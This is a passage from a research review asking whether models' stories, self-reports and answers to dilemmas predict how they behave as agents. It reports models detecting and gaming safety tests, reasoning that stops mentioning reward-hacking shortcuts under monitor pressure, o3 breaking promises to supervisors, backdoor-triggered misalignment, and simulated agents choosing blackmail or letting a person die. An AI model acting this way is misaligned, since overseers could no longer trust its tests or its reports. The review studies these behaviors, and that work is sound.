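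Kutasov and colleagues, on the other hand, found that the benefits of their documents survived further training. The two results are compatible because further training rewarded good conduct in both cases, so it worked against the documents about cheating and in the same direction as the documents about Claude's principles.

All this research is about how a model's reading affects its behavior. A tester who reads a model's stories relies on a different link, between the model's writing and its behavior. A child may become kinder after reading about kind people, but a teacher still can't tell from a child's pirate story whether the child steals. Kutasov and colleagues tested how their models behaved and how they answered questions about Claude's principles, but not whether the better-behaved models also wrote stories with gentler AI characters.

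The same training stories may well have changed both a model's fiction and its conduct. If so, a tester who compared models with and without that training would find that the two go together. But the connection could disappear when misconduct has another source. A model that learned to cheat because its training rewarded cheating on programming tasks might still write stories about honest robots.

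### What would separate the explanations

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that research on AI scheming isn't yet rigorous enough to support strong claims in either direction. It compares this research with the once-exciting attempts to teach apes language, which failed partly because researchers had not specified what would count as evidence. Testers who use a model's stories as a probe can specify this before they read any of them.

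| Observation | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Most models write schemers when asked for science fiction, and few do when asked for an office comedy | Genre convention |
| Schemers become rare when the tester removes words such as "shutdown" from the prompt | Cues in the prompt |
| A model writes schemers equally often before and after its assistant training | Imitation of training text |
| A model writes convincing schemers and convincing saints on request, but rarely chooses a schemer when free to choose | Skill at portraying others |
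| One model chooses schemers much more often than other models do, across many genres and neutral prompts | A tendency of that model, at least in fiction |

Even the last observation would not show that the tendency affects the model's conduct. To find out, researchers could start from one model and train 20 copies, each on different examples, to hide their mistakes in simulated office work. They would train another 20 on the same kind of work without the deception. Neither group's training would include fiction. All 40 copies would then write stories from the same neutral prompts, and readers would judge the characters without knowing which group wrote each story. If the deceptive copies write more deceitful characters, stories can reveal at least this kind of disposition.

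The researchers should also train further copies to write deceitful characters and then watch them do the office work. If those copies write like the deceptive ones but work honestly, a deceitful Marlow could have come from either a deceptive model or an honest one.

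## Can the one being tested see through an indirect test?

Test-takers can often see through an indirect test. People with no training have faked schizophrenia and depression on the Rorschach and ambition on the TAT, although a few scores have proved hard to fake. Many recent AI models detect that a task is a test, and what they infer it measures can change how they behave. Developers can also train a model on the probe itself, a problem psychologists rarely faced.

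Proponents of projective tests considered disguise one of the tests' main advantages. Anyone can see the purpose of a questionnaire item about stealing from an employer, but few people know how an examiner interprets seeing a butterfly in an inkblot. Lilienfeld and colleagues write that proponents usually claim the tests get past people's conscious defenses and reveal conflicts they don't know they have. People taking the Rorschach know that it is a test, and the disguise hides only what the examiner will score. It therefore fails if they can guess what is scored, or if they can produce the right sort of answer without knowing the scoring rules.

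### Faking illness, ambition and health

In 1980, Albert, Fox and Kahn collected Rorschach records from four groups and asked experts on the test to diagnose the people who had produced them.

| Who took the test | Share of diagnoses that were psychosis |
|---|---|
| Patients with paranoid schizophrenia | 48% |
| People faking it after hearing a description of the disorder | 72% |
| People faking it without a description | 46% |
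| Healthy people answering honestly | 24% |

The experts diagnosed psychosis more often in the informed fakers than in the real patients. They also diagnosed it in about a quarter of cases where a healthy person had answered honestly. Each group had only a handful of people, so the exact percentages mean little, but experts who could detect faking would be unlikely to have diagnosed the fakers more often than the patients.

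Depression seems no harder to imitate. In a 1988 study by Meisner, students who were not depressed tried to appear depressed. They gave fewer answers than students who took the test normally, and more morbid ones. People can guess that seeing a dead bat suggests depression more than seeing a live one does, even if they haven't read Exner's manual.

The TAT has the same weakness. In 1974, David Holmes found that untrained people could, when asked, respond as someone with a strong need for achievement would. This is unsurprising, since most of the features that earn points are easy to guess. In a second experiment, he found that people could also keep their own personalities out of their stories.

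Other scores are harder to fake. In a 1994 study, Bornstein and colleagues told students to answer as a very dependent or a very independent person would. Scores on a dependency questionnaire moved in the requested direction, but scores on the Rorschach's dependency scale hardly changed, probably because few students would guess that seeing fried shrimp on a plate in an inkblot counts toward dependence.

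Another contrary finding comes from criminal defendants. Ganellen and colleagues (1996) identified defendants whose MMPI results suggested that they were exaggerating mental illness. These defendants gave more dramatic inkblot answers than the others, but did not score higher on the Rorschach's measures of psychosis. Unlike students in a laboratory, they had much to gain from a diagnosis. However, the researchers had to infer from the MMPI who was faking, and any mistakes would have made the groups look more alike than they were.

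The 1980 and 1996 results may be compatible. The experts in 1980 judged whole records, and dramatic answers could easily have influenced them. The measures of psychosis depend more on whether an answer makes sense and fits the blot.

The evidence on hiding illness is thinner. In 1994, Ganellen reported on 16 airline pilots who had to be evaluated after treatment for alcohol or drug problems. They answered the MMPI defensively and looked healthy on it, while their Rorschach results showed distress and self-criticism. The Rorschach's indirectness may have kept them from hiding their distress, but the norms of the time made ordinary people look disturbed, so pilots with nothing to hide might have had similar results. GenPT leaves much the same doubt, since a job-interview instruction mostly failed to change its diagnoses, but those diagnoses hardly agreed from one condition to the next.

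The dependency scale probably resisted faking because its scoring rules are obscure. That protects it from faking by students, but a language model may have read the rules. Han and colleagues found that models can already produce target scores on familiar questionnaires, and published guides explain how to score inkblots and picture stories.

### How often models notice that they are taking a test

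With language models, researchers worry first about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this by showing models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a small group of people.

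Awareness of being tested has since spread to Chinese models. The laboratory Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had shown almost none of this awareness only months earlier and were now close to American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro remarked in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional.

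Even a test of ability can fail if the test-taker recognizes it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, recognized the exercise as a known benchmark and decrypted the answers.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to the highlights discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra may not be more aware than its predecessor, since it might only mention its suspicions more often. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, sometimes without saying so.

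Anthropic looks for silent awareness by examining a model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from a set of simulated situations, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, and three other recent Claude models did in 32% to 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little information about how, or how much, the model's behavior changed. A model that behaved better because it suspected a test would count the same as one that behaved worse.

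### Guessing what the test measures

The experiments on people suggest that knowing about a test matters less than knowing what it measures, and the same seems to be true of models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests with their behavior in similar situations during real use. In these long tasks, an agent ran into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do.

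Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models did worse in the tests than in real use, contrary to the usual fear that a model behaves well only while somebody is watching. The gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of what the test was for. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation did not change its success rate significantly, but naming the correct purpose or a wrong one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

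A quick experiment on Claude points the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without one line in the prompt describing it as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

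The added line revealed both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured, so this result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a flawed programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, which suggests it had learned to avoid obvious traps more than to avoid cheating.

Beliefs about the grader can matter more than beliefs about the test. *当AI学会"看人下菜碟"* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, describes an experiment on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in July 2026. The researchers trained two copies of the model on documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor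 not to edit a file that it had to edit to finish its work.

A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers trained these beliefs into the model because stating them in the prompt might have made it suspect a test. A probe that reveals what its grader rewards could therefore push such a model toward whichever answer is rewarded.

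All of this evidence comes from tasks with tools and files, and stories and dilemmas may be easier or harder to recognize as tests. In the nearest comparison, Needham and colleagues' study, models were better at spotting tests among agent transcripts than among chats. But chats include far more than requests for stories, so the result doesn't apply directly to story-based tests.

Whether a model can tell that it is being tested probably depends largely on the prompt. People ask chatbots for stories every day, so a plain request for one arouses little suspicion. An inkblot with the question "What might this be?" is easy to recognize as a Rorschach test, and a dilemma about an AI that could deceive its overseers is almost as easy to recognize as a test. Even a model that recognizes a story prompt as a test may write as usual if it doesn't guess that someone will treat the villain as evidence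 about the model itself.

### When developers train on the answers

Human test-takers can prepare too. In 2009 a Canadian doctor put all ten Rorschach cards on Wikipedia, which dismayed many psychologists. But a person who has studied the cards must still remember what they learned and decide to use it, whereas a developer can reward or penalize a model's answers thousands of times, until the model gives different answers by default.

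Google has estimated how such pressure affects a model's written reasoning, which a monitor might check for signs of cheating. It looked at how often a model mentioned its shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task properly) during a small training run in which the reasoning could affect the model's reward.

According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning over the course of training, but the shortcuts themselves did not become rarer. Features of the model's solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

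If shortcuts increased as much as those features did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious terms would have reported a great improvement.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence. Google took the figures from one small run that did not contribute to any production model, so they don't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

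The same could happen with stories. Suppose a company notices that its chatbot keeps inventing scheming AIs like Marlow, and penalizes these stories until they stop. The chatbot would then get a perfect score whether the training had made it less inclined to scheme or had only taught it to write about loyal warehouse AIs or recognize the company's test prompts.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training on stories about well-behaved AIs can improve a model's conduct, which they tested separately in simulated tasks. A company that penalizes a model for writing treacherous characters, and then judges the model by counting them, has no such test, so it can't tell whether it has changed anything but the stories. That danger is probably greater for stories than it was for the reasoning in Google's run. The reasoning was at least about the task the model was doing, while a model can change its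 stories about warehouses and still run a warehouse the same way.

Using a probe to choose between models has a milder form of the same effect. If a company trains 20 versions and releases the one that writes the gentlest stories, it may have picked the least dangerous version or just the one with the blandest fiction. If every company does this, nearly all released models will write gentle stories. Their scores will then hardly vary, so researchers can't use them to distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, even if they could in the validation studies.

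## Do answers to questions and hypothetical cases predict how a model responds?

Answers to questions and hypothetical cases usually predict a model's responses only weakly. A language model's general description of its own habits predicts little about how it answers users. Its answers about one specific behavior are better predictors, partly because the question and the test of the behavior are in the same conversation. People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas are also a rough guide at best to what they do when somebody may get hurt. Most research on models tries to predict short written answers, which should be easier to predict than what a model does in a long task with tools.

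### Would you shock one mouse to save five?

Psychologists have long studied moral judgment with trolley dilemmas, in which a person can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one bystander instead of five. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built a real version with mice. Students saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock.

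Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button. Of 83 others who only read a description of the experiment, 66% said they would.

The first group had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas online, one to two weeks before the experiment. Their ratings did not significantly predict who pressed the button, but in the second group, ratings of the same dilemmas did predict who said they would press it. Converted roughly into correlations, the results were about .08 for the real choice and .21 for the hypothetical one.

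Other psychologists pointed out that the difference between those two figures was not itself statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, agreed and said the study was too small to settle the matter. The second group also answered the mouse question after the ten dilemmas, apparently in the same sitting, so some of them may just have been staying consistent with their earlier answers. Students who faced the real version were, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come, although most felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the most skeptical students did not change the results.

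The dilemmas did predict how people felt about the real decision. Students who had favored harming one to save several felt less doubt and discomfort, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice somebody in the hypothetical dilemmas (r = .24), but the researchers found no link between those traits and pressing the real button. Two sets of written answers can therefore agree with each other even when neither predicts behavior well.

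In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants had to decide whether to let two people receive a real, painful shock or have a third person take it instead. This time the hypothetical answers did predict the real choices, "moderately" according to the paper's abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in an essay for general readers, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

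Participants then watched the volunteers receive the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly, and their first choice did not help predict their second. In this experiment, knowing who had been hurt the last time changed what many people did, and written dilemmas usually leave that information out.

### Asking models about their own habits

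Most researchers who have compared models' self-reports with their behavior used questionnaires written for people. When the answers didn't match the behavior, it was unclear whether models describe themselves badly or whether human traits such as extraversion don't suit them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore used 240 new statements about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or giving more background than the user asked for. The 25 models each rated every statement 30 times for how well it described them, and the ratings grouped into five traits.

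Each model then answered 20 everyday requests five times each, for a total of 2,500 answers across all models. One request was for restaurant recommendations, and a model could answer with a firm opinion or a neutral list. LLM judges rated all the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

| Trait | What high scorers say they do | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with LLM judges |
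|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | .18 | .53 |
| Deference | Stick to the request and withhold judgment | -.10 | .14 |
| Guardedness | Refuse ambiguous requests | -.14 | -.11 |
| Boldness | Give original, confident opinions | .10 | -.11 |
| Verbosity | Add disclaimers, preambles and offers | .40 | .20 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 |

The models described themselves very consistently. When Contreras compared the first 15 rounds with the last 15, the trait scores correlated at .965 or higher. But these descriptions were mostly unrelated to what readers saw.

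The human ratings were noisy, but not enough to explain the low correlations. Given the ratings' reliability, the correlations could have been as high as .55 to .78, depending on the trait. Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people rated it most reliably and agreed with the LLM judges about which models were cautious (r = .63). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The result for deference is less informative because every model scored below 2 out of 5, so the scores varied too little to predict much.

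Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation was .40, or about .71 after correcting for measurement error, but with only 25 models the true uncorrected value could be anywhere from -.18 to .70. Contreras estimates that confirming the correlation would take about 50 models. The verbosity score hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12). It predicted somewhat better how often a model offered to do more (r = .35), which is closer to what the statements asked about.

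For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with the LLM judges than with people. Answer length and formatting did not explain this, and no judge rated models from its own company. Perhaps the judges and the models they rated have learned similar ideas of what a helpful assistant sounds like. But the evidence for a real difference is thin, because it comes from one test (p = .04) on the trait with the largest gap of the five. If the gap is real, a company that checked its questionnaire only against LLM judges would conclude that the questionnaire worked.

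### Matching the question to the case

A general statement such as "I am bold" may fail to predict a model's responses because it covers too many situations. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by deriving the test cases from the questionnaire. They took statements from human questionnaires about empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions, and turned each into a statement about advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that upset people do so.

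They generated 2,480 situational judgment tests from 155 such statements. Each is a short request for advice with two possible courses of action, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. Three people checked whether each case tested its statement, and the researchers kept the 2,262 that all three approved. The models wrote their advice in a sentence or two, and an LLM judge recorded which action they recommended.

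Even with this close match, self-reports from 25 models predicted their advice poorly. All the models placed themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, how strongly it agreed with each statement also did not reliably predict its advice in the matching cases.

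The impulsiveness result is not as bad as it sounds, because the midpoint of a rating scale and half of a set of invented cases are different standards. With different cases, the same models might have recommended caution most of the time. The rankings are better evidence because they don't depend on where the midpoint lies. But ranking models is useful only if they differ, and these often didn't. Even in cases that divided people evenly, ten models from different families agreed with one another more than 83% of the time.

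The models had stable tendencies in the advice they gave, so random variation can't explain why the questionnaire failed to detect them. When the researchers repeated a case that divided people evenly, a model typically recommended the same action more than 90% of the time.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, had more success with specific questions. In people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a particular behavior at more than about .20, but a stated intention to do a specific thing correlates with doing it at about .47. So they gave 11 models two kinds of questionnaire, a broad one that asked, for example, whether the model saw itself as cautious, and a specific one that asked whether it intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

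The model then played the card game or did one of three other tasks, with the questionnaire still in the conversation. The researchers repeated this under 54 settings for each model, varying the randomness of its answers, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire. They also ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

| Task | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
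|---|---|---|
| Reporting confidence honestly | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | -.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | -.59 | -.66 |

In the same conversation, correlations for the first three tasks averaged .40, within the range found in people. The broad questionnaire showed no predictive value. Only 3 of its 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than chance would usually produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

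The comparison with people needs some care because the average of .40 leaves out implicit bias, and including that task lowers it to .25. On that task, a model sorted words more stereotypically under settings where it expressed a stronger intention to be fair. The researchers had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show a similar reversal. But a tester who relied on the stated intention would have wrongly predicted less stereotyped sorting.

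The human figure also comes from comparing different people, while Kocielnik and colleagues compared one model with itself under different settings. Their correlations show whether a model acts more honestly in the settings where it reports a more honest attitude. A company choosing between models would want to know whether the models that report better intentions also behave better, and the correlations don't show that.

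### When the question changes the behavior

Suppose the shop asks an applicant whether he intends to hand back any extra change, and five minutes later gives him too much. He will probably return it because he has just said he would. The shop would find that stated intentions predict honesty very well, but would learn little about what he will do on an ordinary day when nobody has just asked him.

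The same thing seems to have happened with sycophancy, where the correlation fell from .47 to -.07 once the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar across the two conditions (r = .59), but their sycophancy in one condition was, on average, unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (r = -.02). For one Qwen model the correlation was -.96, so the settings that made it most sycophantic in one condition made it least sycophantic in the other. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire acted as a weak instruction, in that models tended to adopt a way of behaving when asked to evaluate it.

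The honesty result is more encouraging because most of the correlation remained after the separation. A plausible explanation is that training shaped both what the models said about confidence and how they reported it, so the answers could correlate without either influencing the other. The researchers consider this explanation provisional.

Across all the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive link between questionnaire answers and behavior when the two were measured in separate conversations. For the Qwen model, the link fell from .72 to -.14. A tester who had validated the questionnaire on Claude 4.5 Haiku and then used it on Qwen would have had no warning that it didn't predict Qwen's behavior.

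Giving the models 30 different characters to play generally made their self-descriptions more stable from one conversation to the next, but none of the other nine models gained a clear link between self-descriptions and behavior. For honesty, the link became weaker. A chatbot given a cautious persona could reliably call itself cautious and still take the same risks as before.

### Do models choose the tasks they say they prefer?

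Some self-reports predict choices made in a separate conversation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. Explaining code tended to score high, and counting from one to a billion scored low. In new conversations, the models saw two tasks, picked one and carried it out.

All five models were more likely to pick the task they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task 12 points higher on average. When it switched, its two ratings did not differ significantly. The ratings and the choices came from separate conversations, so a model couldn't have been trying to stay consistent with its earlier answer.

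Ratings also correlated with how well the models did the tasks, as scored by an LLM judge. The correlation was about .33 for ratings given beforehand and about .41 for ratings given afterwards, when the finished work was already in the conversation.

The ratings do predict choices, but they may reflect differences between the tasks more than differences between the models. Almost anyone would rather explain a piece of code than count to a billion, and would expect to do it better. A tester could check this by using one model's ratings to predict another model's choices. If GPT-4o's ratings predict Llama's choices as well as Llama's own ratings do, they reflect a shared sense of which tasks are worthwhile, and the tester has learned nothing about Llama in particular.

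The researchers also added short messages to the tasks. When a message said that effort was pointless, the models reported less motivation, avoided the task if they had a choice, and performed worse on it. Nahum and colleagues take this as further evidence that motivation organizes the models' behavior. But such a message is close to an instruction not to try, and a model that follows it will both report less motivation and do less work. The link between the models' motivation ratings and their choice of tasks when no such message was added is better evidence.

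### Dilemmas and models with unusual training

Chiu and colleagues built AIRiskDilemmas, the best-known collection of dilemmas for models, and used it to work out which values each model tended to favor when choosing between two actions. They report that these values predicted risky behavior both within the dilemmas and on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests.

The result within the dilemmas is weaker evidence than the HarmBench result because the values and the risks are labels on the same actions. If actions that favor loyalty often also involve deception, a model that prefers loyalty will pick deceptive actions almost by definition. HarmBench is a better criterion because it uses different prompts and tests whether the model helps with something harmful. But it still consists of written requests and replies, and a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may not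 be equally careful with a company's files.

Questions have worked better for detecting models that researchers deliberately changed. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to take the riskier financial option, using examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked about themselves afterwards, the models used words such as "bold" and reported a greater appetite for risk. Models trained to write insecure code also described their code as insecure.

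*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, shows that questions can reveal changes in a model's behavior in areas that seem unrelated to its training. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, then asked it open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the ordinary GPT-4o never did. At that rate, a single answer would usually look harmless, but 20 independent answers would all look harmless only about 1% of the time.

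Both studies, though, compared known groups that were very far apart, so the results don't show that the same questions can rank released models, which probably differ much less. The questions can also miss a disposition that appears only in certain circumstances. When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only if the prompt contained a trigger, it gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise.

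### Why some questions work and others don't

Specific questions generally predict a model's responses better than broad ones, and asking about the behavior that matters takes a tester no extra effort. But specificity isn't enough, because Taubenfeld and colleagues matched their statements very closely to the cases and the self-reports still failed to predict the responses.

Giving a model the questionnaire and the behavioral test in the same conversation also raises the correlation between them, but it doesn't make the questionnaire a more useful probe. In deployment, the model won't have a questionnaire about sycophancy in its context when a user presses it to agree. A correlation measured in a shared conversation is therefore likely to be too high, and for sycophancy the correlation depended entirely on the questionnaire being in context.

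The third influence is how closely the probe resembles the criterion. In the mouse study, ratings of written dilemmas predicted answers to another written dilemma better than they predicted who pressed the button, although the study was too small to show that this difference was real. A researcher can nearly always find a good correlation by choosing a criterion that looks like the probe. For example, half of the AIRiskDilemmas would probably predict the other half very well. That would show that the score is reliable, but not that it predicts deceptive behavior, because both halves consist of multiple-choice questions about deception.

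The resemblance helps only when the probe is close to the behavior of interest. Asking a model which of two tasks it would rather do is close to letting it choose between them, but asking it for a story about a warehouse is not close to testing whether it would falsify records.

### A bad questionnaire doesn't make a good inkblot

When self-report fails, testers may use stories or hypothetical cases instead. They still need evidence that the responses predict behavior, as they did with McClelland's picture stories.

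Besides the 240 statements, the models in Contreras answered 60 questions that each described a hypothetical situation and asked which of four responses they would be most likely to give. The models' rankings on the same tendencies were unrelated across the two kinds of question (r = -.07).

The statements mostly failed to predict behavior. The situations evidently measure something else, which might predict behavior better or might not be useful either. Contreras compared only the statements with human ratings, but released the situation answers with the rest of the data. Another researcher could correlate those answers with the ratings of the 25 models without asking the models anything more.

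## Do indirect probes predict what models do as agents?

Nobody has shown that indirect probes predict what models do as agents. No published study seems to have tested whether models that write more sinister stories, or pick riskier options in dilemmas, also behave worse when they work with tools and files. The nearest evidence comes from asking models hypothetical questions. A model's answers sometimes predict the situations in which it will do something, but they have rarely predicted which of several models will do it most.

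A probe might predict how one model's behavior varies across situations but not how models differ from each other, or the reverse. Similarly, a shop owner might know whether one cashier is more tempted by cash or by stock without knowing which of ten cashiers is most likely to steal. Most studies of agents have compared situations within one model, but a company deciding which model to release has to compare models.

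### Asking about an action, then assigning the task

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) made both comparisons. The benchmark concerns when an agent should go ahead and when it should check with the user. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable, but deleting it permanently may not be.

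Ten models first judged a proposed action in each scenario by choosing whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and the option to ask the user a question.

All ten models asked the user less often when doing tasks than when judging what to do. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose judgments agreed most with those of three human annotators, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked a question in 4.2% of the tasks.

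Within each model, the judgments still predicted tool use. The more often a model said it would act in a scenario, the more often it used the proposed tool there (r = .41 to .75). But the judgments didn't predict how the models ranked against each other. Models that more often said they would act were, if anything, less likely to use the tool (a rank correlation of -.49). This is weak evidence of a reversal, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about .65 to be statistically significant, and this one nearly vanished without the two Gemini models.

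The wording of the question may be part of the problem. Switching between equivalent wordings changed the rate at which a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points, and different models reacted to different wordings. A ranking of models based on one wording therefore partly reflects that wording.

The judging version also listed asking for permission among the answers, while the tasks never mentioned permission. A model that wouldn't have thought to ask could still recognize asking as the sensible choice on a list. Pochampally can't tell how much this mattered, because the two versions differed in several ways. An inability to follow rules is an unlikely cause, since three of the models made the right decision at least 97% of the time when they had a written rule to apply.

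### Forecasts of blackmail and broken rules

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, looked at more serious misconduct. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and measured how often each misbehaved in different situations. They then compared several ways of predicting those rates. Three of their tests observed agents breaking rules or doing harm:

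- Under growing pressure, an agent could use a forbidden tool that worked as well as the permitted one.
- An airline's customer service agent dealt with customers who demanded changes that the airline's policy prohibits.
- An agent in a fictional company could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die.

| How the researchers made the prediction | Forbidden tool | Airline policy | Blackmail, leaks and deaths |
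|---|---|---|---|
| The model said how often it would misbehave | .00 | .01 | .19 |
| The model saw the actual test material first | .06 | .11 | .18 |
| The model saw the material and predicted what AI agents in general would do | .43 | -.09 | .27 |
| The model responded to newly invented scenarios | .11 | -.05 | .56 |

The figures are average correlations across situations within each model, so they don't show whether a probe can rank models. Direct questions predicted behavior poorly. When asked about the forbidden tool, the models denied that they would ever use it. Across all nine tests in the study, models' answers about themselves predicted their behavior no better than their answers about AI agents in general (.24 and .28, a difference well within chance). They also rated their own likelihood of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than that of a generic agent. Their answers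 seem to come from a general idea of how AI assistants behave, with a flattering adjustment when the question is about themselves.

The .56 is the most encouraging result for indirect probes. GPT-5.5 wrote new scenarios from a short description of the test, the models responded to them, and another model graded whether they misbehaved. No one had tuned the method on this test. But the method averaged only .14 over all nine tests, and the .56 was its one clear success. The method is also closer to a small simulation than to an inkblot or a story, since it grades what the model does in the scenario.

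Oddly, the correlation fell to .27 when GPT-5.5 could see the original test material. The new scenarios copied the original's email inbox but usually left out the pressure that had led models to misbehave. In one original scenario, some models let a person die in as many as 85% of runs, but they behaved well in nearly all the copies. A probe evidently has to reproduce the difficult decision, not just resemble the real task.

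Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never misbehaved in the third test, so the researchers had no misbehavior to predict for them. A probe can't be shown to work on models like these, even though a developer would most like to know about their rare failures.

### Preferences that affect advice but not work

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether a model works harder for causes it prefers. Five models compared 72 possible recipients of donations, two at a time. In separate conversations, the models then advised users on where to donate. Their advice closely matched their preferences, with rank correlations of .94 to .98.

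The researchers then told each model that a user would donate prize money to a particular recipient if the model answered correctly. On a reading test, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even the clearest effect was under one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, including web research and computer security puzzles, no model did significantly better for its five favorite recipients than for its five least favorite.

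The last result is only weak evidence that there was no effect. Each model attempted the security puzzles 400 times for each group of recipients. If it solved about half, a difference between groups had to be roughly 7 percentage points to be significant, so an effect as small as the one on the reading test would have gone unnoticed. But the contrast with the advice task, which was nearly the same as stating a preference, is still large.

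### When answers in chat did track behavior

Claude 4's mostly chat-based safety training had not prepared it for tasks with tools. In Anthropic's later experiments, though, models' answers in chat were correlated with their behavior as agents. Kutasov and colleagues trained experimental models on different collections of documents about Claude's principles. They asked each model open-ended questions about those principles and measured how often it resorted to blackmail in the simulated office. Models that gave better answers blackmailed less often, and the researchers describe the correlation as high.

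This is the best existing evidence that written answers can rank models by how they behave as agents. But the models were closely related and had received different amounts and mixtures of the same kind of training. Suppose a shop gives its cashiers between zero and ten days of honesty training. Those with more training may score higher on an honesty quiz and also steal less, so quiz scores would predict theft among them. The owner could not assume that the quiz would also pick out the honest people among outside applicants, some of whom had only read a book about shop rules. Released models from different companies are more like those applicants than like the cashiers.

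The result is most useful to a developer who wants to monitor a single training method. If scores on the questions stop rising from one version to the next, the method may have stopped working. The developer would still need to repeat the blackmail test periodically, because another change in training could mean that the scores no longer predict its results.

### How much the situation matters

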